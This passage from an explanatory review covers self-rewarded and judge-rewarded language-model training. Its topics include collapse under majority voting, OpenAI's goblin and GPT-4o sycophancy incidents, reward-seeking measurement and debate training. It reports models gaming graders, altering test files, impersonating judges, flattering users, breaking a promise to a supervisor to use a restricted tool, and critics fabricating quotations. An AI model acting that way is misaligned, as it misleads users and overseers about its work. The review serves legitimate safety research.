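He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO with five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, two forms of entropy, and the probability of the whole solution. All five produced early gains and then a decline, and training collapsed by about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. In the main majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising.

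Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led models to write very short solutions, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy often led them to pad their solutions with repeated tokens, which are easy to predict and so lower the average entropy.

Adding a KL penalty to majority voting delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The penalty can barely hold the policy back because its coefficient was 0.005, and at that value the ideal update in the formula multiplies the majority answer's weight by e²⁰⁰. Collapse came sooner with more samples per question, within 220 steps with 16 samples and within 180 with 32. Runs with eight or fewer remained stable for a full pass through the data.

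#### Small sets of questions

The number of training problems made a larger difference. In runs of 600 steps each, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds. With 32 problems, the policy moved only 0.057 nats from its starting point, about half as far as with 512.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest a reason. On a small set of questions, the policy soon settles on an answer to each one, so all its solutions agree and the votes stop changing the policy. On a large set, the policy keeps meeting new questions, and giving the same answer to all of them eventually becomes easier than solving them. The limit must depend on the model and its training, since their larger model did well on 919 AIME problems.

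Small training sets suit *test-time training*, in which developers train a model on the questions they want it to answer. He et al. did this with 40 competition problems, and accuracy rose on those problems and on AIME 2024 without a later collapse. However, training may improve only slightly on a majority vote from the original model, as Shafayat et al. found in their tests.

#### Strong and weak starting models

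These rewards also work better when the starting model's confident answers are usually right. He et al. trained seven models using majority votes as rewards and recorded the step at which each collapsed, meaning that fewer than 1% of its rewards were correct. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. The first to collapse, at step 34, gained 0.4 percentage points on AIME 2024 from training on true answers, while the last, at step 383, gained 17.1.

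The researchers propose using this collapse step to choose models for reinforcement learning, since finding it can take less than a fifth as many generated tokens as a standard training run. By their own definition, finding it involves measuring the share of correct rewards, which requires true answers, although they say the method needs none.

A model can sometimes get more reliable rewards by checking its work than by measuring its confidence. He et al. tested this on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Using the policy's own written yes-or-no verdicts as rewards led to higher accuracy than using a confidence reward based on entropy. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as training pushed the policy toward exploiting them, and then recovered.

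### Measuring the self-confirming loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* defines a measure for each of the three causes to which it attributes self-reinforced mistakes. For each solution i, let rᵢ be the reward used in training, rᵢ* the correct reward, and sᵢ the reward that the policy's own answers alone would produce. Then

- noise = average of |rᵢ − rᵢ*|
- self-feedback = 1 − average of |rᵢ − sᵢ|
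- skew = (under-reward / over-reward) − (accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

Under-reward is credit that right answers should have received but did not, and over-reward is credit that wrong answers received. If errors were equally likely on right and wrong answers, the two ratios in the skew would be equal. A negative skew therefore means the errors favour wrong answers.

Across the two questions in the lock-in example, the noise rises from 0.35 to 0.40 over two updates. Self-feedback stays at 1 because the policy's own votes determine every reward. The skew falls from +0.21 to −0.33 because the wrong majority answer receives more undeserved reward and there are fewer right answers left to be wrongly denied it.

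To separate the effects, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic problems and added controlled noise to the correct rewards. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough of it caused collapse. At the same level of noise, over-reward did more harm than under-reward, because crediting a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat it, while withholding credit from a right one weakens a useful update. Stronger self-feedback helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

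*TRUER* (2026) also found that, late in a majority-vote training run, 82% of reward errors came from rewarding wrong answers. The overall share of correct rewards still looked high because it counted the many wrong answers that fell outside the majority and correctly received no reward.

#### Two models instead of one

As a remedy, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* trains two models together and pools their answers. The reward combines the majority vote with each answer's share of the pool, and gives the vote more weight when the models are confident. If the majority answer has a share of 0.6 and confidence is also 0.6, a solution with that answer earns 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84. An answer with a share of 0.2 earns 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so minority answers still receive some reward. Training also uses fewer majority solutions when confidence is low. At the end, the researchers merge the two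 models into one.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Source of reward | Accuracy of single answers | At least one of eight answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Policy's written verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of answers that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
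| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method without true answers | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two models together | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The two-model method nearly matches training on true answers. But every method without true answers reduced the chance that at least one of eight answers was right. This fits the lock-in example, where training removes right answers that were in the minority. Using two models reduces this loss of right answers, but a mistake that both models make can still win the vote.

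The table also shows that lower noise does not guarantee better training. The paper proves that when the right answer is the second most common, rewarding each answer by its share produces less noise than a majority vote. In the first question of the lock-in example, if there were three other answers with a probability of 0.1 each, the noise would be 0.40 with share-based rewards and 0.70 with majority voting. Yet majority voting led to clearly higher accuracy in the table.

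### Filtering the questions or grounding the reward

In the experiments described so far, people wrote the questions. In self-play, a *proposer* writes tasks and a *solver* attempts them, and developers often use one model for both roles. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a system depends more on correct rewards or on good tasks.

In one study, Qwen3-4B was trained both as a proposer, which wrote short Python programs, and as a solver, which predicted their output. The solver's reward was either a check against the true output or the share of its 16 answers that agreed with each other. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, and failure was judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

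The researchers repeated the experiment with a simple language for integer expressions, in which every valid program has exactly one output. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the simple language.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
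| On | Agreement | Own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Rewarding agreement worked almost as well as checking the true output when the filter was used, but without the filter every Python run collapsed under either reward. When agreement was the reward, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy reached nearly 1.0, the maximum, within about 200 steps. When the reward used the true output, the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output varied between runs or depended on details such as how Python displays decimals, so the solver no longer learned anything useful from the check.

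Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than the reward, but the results in the simple language complicate this. Without the filter, the solver there did not collapse if its reward used the true output, although it improved little or not at all. The filter also brings in outside information about which tasks have a clear answer, because it runs each program. Even when tasks have clear answers, rewarding agreement can still lead to collapse, as it did when Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on the DAPO problems.

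In Python, the solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They suggest that a proposer rewarded using true outputs writes cleaner programs, on which the solver can reach agreement faster, whether or not its answers are correct. In the simple language, however, final accuracy was higher with true outputs, so the effect may not be general.

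A filter also has to be strict. Pu and colleagues used agreement as the solver's reward and let through a random share of the programs that failed the check. At 5%, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on new tasks of the same kind barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy on those new tasks was 0.651 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%. Average accuracy over a wider mix of tasks was still slightly above its starting level at 40%, so anyone tracking only that average would have missed the collapse.

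Loosening the filter partway through training was no safer. When the researchers trained with the strict filter for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of the failed programs, accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400. By step 450 it had dropped to 0.420, compared with 0.674 under the strict filter.

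## How an evaluator's preferences spread beyond the task it graded

An evaluator grades answers to particular prompts, but training on its grades changes weights that the policy uses for every prompt. A habit rewarded in one setting can therefore appear in others, and in later models trained on the policy's outputs.

### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, each with its own system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI eventually traced the goblins to a reward for fitting this personality.

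OpenAI saw the first signs in November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Staff checked its answers for verbal tics and, at a safety researcher's request, added "goblin" and "gremlin" to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI began to trace the cause only after GPT-5.4 brought a larger one.

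The second investigation compared ChatGPT's personalities. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This difference does not prove that the reward was responsible, since a playful prompt could produce playful metaphors by itself.

To check the reward, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. A reward with no preference would favour them in about half. The 76.2% figure counts datasets, so it does not measure how often individual answers scored higher or by how much.

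The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not directly explain the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the rate with the prompt tripled from 2% to 6%, for example, the rate without it might triple from 0.1% to 0.3%. OpenAI inferred from this that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The inference is reasonable, but some other reward that favoured the words could have raised both rates, and OpenAI did not report training a model without the Nerdy reward for comparison.

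The pattern was less even in real conversations. According to an OpenAI chart, mentions of goblins rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, but fell under Efficient and Professional. The chart compares released models answering real users, so it does not necessarily contradict the training samples, but it suggests that a personality's instructions can limit a habit.

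The words then reached the next generation of models. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarding playful answers makes a distinctive word more common, and developers then fine-tune on some of the model's outputs. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained the words, but did not publish a test of whether those examples caused that model's habit. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

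OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often afterward. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, still had the habit. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* provides some outside evidence of the trend. It quotes Arena, a site where people compare models, which saw the use of creature words change over successive GPT models in its own traffic, where no such instruction applied.

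### When a habit stays in its setting

Partly in response to the goblin case, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising the user's solution, and cheating on programming tests. They trained a separate model for each habit under each of 15 system prompts, which made 120 models in all. For each one they calculated

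narrowness = strength of the habit under the training prompt − average strength under the other prompts

A model that mentions goblins in 60% of its answers under the training prompt and 10% under the other prompts has a narrowness of 50 percentage points.

Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activations compared with no added system prompt. Habits tended to spread further when the training prompt changed the activations less. The correlation between the size of this change and how closely the habit stayed confined to its training prompt was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. For instance, after Llama was trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a shared default persona influences the model's behaviour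 under every prompt, so training that changes this persona also changes behaviour under prompts not used in training.

Goblins spread much less when the training prompt was "Playful Mentor", which gave a narrowness of 61.9 points. If OpenAI's Nerdy prompt had behaved similarly, most of the goblins would have stayed with it. Earlier training may partly explain why they spread. When the researchers first trained a model on one habit without a system prompt, a second habit learned under a different prompt spread more widely. Training on goblins first reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 points to 7.4. Habits may also spread if developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples without the prompt that produced them. The comparison with OpenAI is loose because these small models learned the habits from examples, not from a reward.

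In a separate experiment with rewards, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems. Their faulty grader accepted a solution if the model supplied its own test function and the function ran without an error. After training under a "Programmer" prompt, the model cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and still cheated on 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating.

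The researchers then repeated the training with a KL penalty that applied only to the model's answers without a system prompt. Cheating fell to at most 0.2% under all four prompts, including the training prompt. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% after ordinary GRPO and 38.0% before training. A standard KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. These accuracy differences are not large compared with the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues think the penalty worked because it made the model less likely to try the exploit during training, and so less likely to be rewarded for it.

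### Preferences carried by scores alone

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge can pass on a preference by scoring text unrelated to it. The policies, which had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal, such as sloths. The policy received no text from the judge. The reward for each list was the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to it, and GRPO compared eight lists at a time. A second run started from the same weights but used a judge that preferred a different animal, such as lemurs.

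After 80 training steps, the researchers asked the two policies about favourite animals and compared the probabilities they gave to the two names. They tried 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two in which the starting model wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the other 46, including six where the lists contained only numbers, the policies had moved detectably towards their judges' animals.

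The preference left traces in the judges' scores that a reader would be unlikely to notice. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and naming an animal in the prompt also changed whether a judge preferred larger or smaller numbers. In two combinations, Kim and Choi trained both policies on the average of the two judges' scores, and the transfer disappeared. Averaging removed the differences between the judges but kept everything they had in common.

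The effects were small. In a typical case, the ratio between the two names' probabilities differed by about 7% between the runs, and the policy rarely named a different animal. The researchers also tried judges with a preference for being rude, harsh or persuasive. Six of 12 combinations showed a detectable effect at the end of training, but in two of those six the policy had moved away from the judge's preference. Where the policy's choice between descriptions of itself shifted towards the judge's preference, the shift was at most one percentage point.

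Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was a different model, even a larger one from the same family. This fits the evidence on preference leakage, which weakened as the judge and the source of the student's data became less closely related. The risk may therefore be greatest when a policy learns from its own scores or those of a close copy. But the reward in this experiment measured how likely a text was under the judge model. The researchers did not test a judge that scores answers against a rubric, which might transfer more or less of its preferences.

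### ChatGPT's users as evaluators

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest advice. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

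A reward signal can lose influence this way even if it doesn't change. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the reward from user ratings scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If user ratings have 20% of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher overall by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. If they have 50%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.10. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

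OpenAI's explanation is also partly inferred. It called the account an early assessment and did not publish tests that isolated each change. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer at the time, which is weak evidence that the advice was good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

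#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests used thumbs ratings as one of their measures, and training had just begun to reward those ratings. A model that had learned to collect approval would do well on both the new reward and the A/B test, so the test was a poor check on that reward.

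Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when A/B tests look good. It also committed to giving more weight to what its testers notice. It planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback. OpenAI did not abandon thumbs ratings, which it still described as often useful.

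### Reward-seeking

Besides particular habits such as goblins and flattery, reinforcement learning may teach a policy the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They use "grader" to mean a reward model in training, the scoring system of a test, or a monitor that oversees a model in use.

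Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, and either can occur without the other. A model can learn to skip difficult programming tests because this has earned reward before, without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeking model may never cheat, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, it can behave exactly like a model that cares about what they want. The two models behave differently only when the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

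A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes a test in which the user asked for an odd number while stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But written reasoning doesn't always reveal reward-seeking. On tests designed to elicit it, two versions of OpenAI's o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases but reasoned about a grader in only 30–32%. Describing a grader in the prompt can also let the model recognise that it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and did what the user wanted.

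#### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through fine-tuning. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, set in a world where OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and another authority (the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law) prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

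The styles were matters of taste, such as using single or double quotation marks in Python. With users as the rival authority, the measure is

grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers single and users prefer double − rate of single quotes when these preferences are reversed

If the first copy uses single quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The rival preference is needed because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume users shared it and adopt the style to please them. To average over several styles, the researchers used differences in log-odds, where a rise from 50% to 73% is about equal to one from 88% to 95%.

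In tests on three models, each trained to please a known authority, the method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks.

#### More training, more reward-seeking

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against all three rivals. When the documents set two of the rivals against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. The gap in the grader's favour rose clearly on short Python tasks,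 but results were mixed on some others.

A second experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a programming task, but it could get the necessary access only by promising a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
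| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Before training on any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the first set did not teach it to lie. The second set made it keep its promise in most cases, even though those documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. The results were similar in a test where the model could falsify a company's regulatory reports.

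Training a model to cheat also increased the grader gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks in which both learned to alter the test files. On one coding style, the average gap for gpt-oss-120b was 33 points before this training and 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 before and 15 after. The documents did not mention altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that specific behaviour.

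This evidence comes from one training run of a 2025 model and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad range of other prompts. A small gap is hard to interpret because it could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that it did not recall the documents during the task. A more capable model might also recognise the beliefs as implanted.

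#### Why a good score becomes weaker evidence

Developers use tests of honesty and safety to tell well-behaved models from others. Suppose an honest model passes such a test 95% of the time and a dishonest one 19% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is honest by five. If the dishonest model detects that the test rewards honesty and also passes 95% of the time, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

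Two copies of the late o3 checkpoint started from the same weights. The copy that had learned of a grader rewarding honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, compared with 13% for the other copy. A model's beliefs about grading are usually unknown, so someone who tested only the first copy could not tell how the model would behave under a different grader, or under none.

Further training may not remove the problem. When developers penalise bad behaviour in a test, a reward-seeking model may learn only that this kind of test rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from an earlier study, in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. They suggest measuring the grader gap during training, because a sudden rise could warn developers that the grader is rewarding something unintended. They have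 not yet tested whether this warning would come early enough to be useful.

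## Helping the judge with independent answers and opposing arguments

A judge model may accept a wrong answer to a problem it could have solved. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how far training can exploit this weakness and tested a simple remedy in which the judge answers the question before grading.

Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou turned off the policy's reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers that training could exploit. On 1,319 new problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that was correct stayed at about 0.20.

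### Plausible wrong answers

Zhou measured accuracy with a hidden check. A program compared each final answer with the answer key, and its results never entered the training or the judge's prompt. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

Suppose 20% of answers are right, and the judge accepts all of these and 90% of the wrong ones. The gap is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The largest possible gap is 1 − accuracy, which occurs when the judge accepts every answer.

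| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on, altered GSM8K problems | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The limit follows from arithmetic, so it would hold whatever caused the gap. The experiment shows that training brought the first two policies close to that limit. A policy that is usually right leaves little room for a gap because it makes few mistakes.

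Zhou argues that a judge shown a finished answer rates how plausible it looks. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. Models that had taken no part in the training also accepted such answers. Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 92% after, and a panel of three model families that had to agree accepted 55%.

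When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, the gap stayed flat and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, so rewarding those verdicts caused the inflation. But the inflation does not always occur. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Answering before grading

Zhou told the judge to solve each of 128 problems itself and reject the policy's answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. Under this rule, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, and a Llama 3.1 8B judge accepted 3.5%. The judge could see the policy's answer under both sets of instructions.

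A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems on its own, so its false positive rate should be at most about 7% if it judges by solving them independently. The judge that was only told to solve the problem exceeded this limit tenfold, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its own. The judge that answered first had a rate well below 7% because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ.

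Zhou also used independent answers as the training reward, this time hiding the policy's answer from the judge. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented false progress, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat. Rewarding correct answers had brought only a small gain, which suggests the policy had little to learn in this set-up.

Some of the benefit may come from extra reasoning. In the experiments with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved problems first had its reasoning turned on and could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that only scored answers could write up to 256.

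#### Where this fails

Writing its own solution first does not help a judge that cannot solve the task. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and different judges then picked the best. When the same small model was the judge, it passed the chosen programs at a rate 0.59 higher than their success rate on hidden tests. This gap grew to 0.64 when the model wrote its own solution first. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same step reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

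The rule also does not protect against mistakes that the judge and the policy share. Training can entrench these mistakes, as it does under majority voting.

Many tasks have no single correct answer. Two good essays on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common, so a judge can't grade an essay by comparing it with one it wrote itself. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

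In the main experiment, the judge was also much better at the task than the policy. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems with reasoning, while the policy solved 20% without reasoning. A judge that accurate could write the answer key itself. Developers need help most when the policy is better at the task than its judge, a case that Wang's experiments with fixed judges barely covered.

### Training with a critic

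In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue in front of a judge who may be less capable than either. The judge only has to check whether a mistake that one side points to is real, rather than find the mistake alone.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as the policy and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

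One model played both solver and critic, with different prompts. The solver reasoned privately and then wrote a solution, and the critic read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers sampled its verdict eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards did not depend on the correct answer, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

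The researchers compared debate with two kinds of training without a critic, one rewarded by the same judge and the other by the answer key.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | declined |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | stayed level |
| Answer key | 77.3% | stayed level |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

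The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all the judge's verdicts are correct and about 0 when they are no better than chance. Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily while the policy's reward rose, but with one it stayed stable for much longer.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and the judge rewarded them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

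#### How strong the comparison is

The evidence for a higher peak is weaker than the evidence for stability. Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and had a single run with the answer key. They estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this estimate is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

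The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training could delay reward hacking without preventing it. To see whether learning had stopped, the researchers matched solvers and critics from different points in training. Neither role improved consistently after about 40% of the run, which makes it less likely that more training would have led the solver to the same decline.

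### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues expected a judge that could not solve the problems to depend more on the debate, so they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts stayed most reliable when the solver could reply to the critique, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable without a critic. Accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge with a critique alone. The reply brought no advantage under the normal judge.

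The arguments got worse. With the weakened judge and no chance for the solver to reply, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had without the reply, and the solver's first answers improved.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong final answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as with the normal prompt. The reward also overrode a prompt that told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely conceded by the end.

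### Why critiques needed a word limit

In early experiments without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

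Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the critic's private reasoning. Training stayed stable under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, a critic with a word limit may not have room to explain a subtle error, and the judge may then accept a flawed solution that a longer critique would have exposed.

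Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the critic has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its objections to the finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. They plan to discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so they accept that the critic may be dishonest as long as the solver improves. They still consider its overconfident objections a drawback, because the limit that controls them may also suppress valid ones.

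A separate experiment suggests that the judge is part of the problem. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict.

### When the critic exploits the judge

In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics with a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The solver's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic agreed with the solution until the final turn, then attacked it when the solver could no longer reply.

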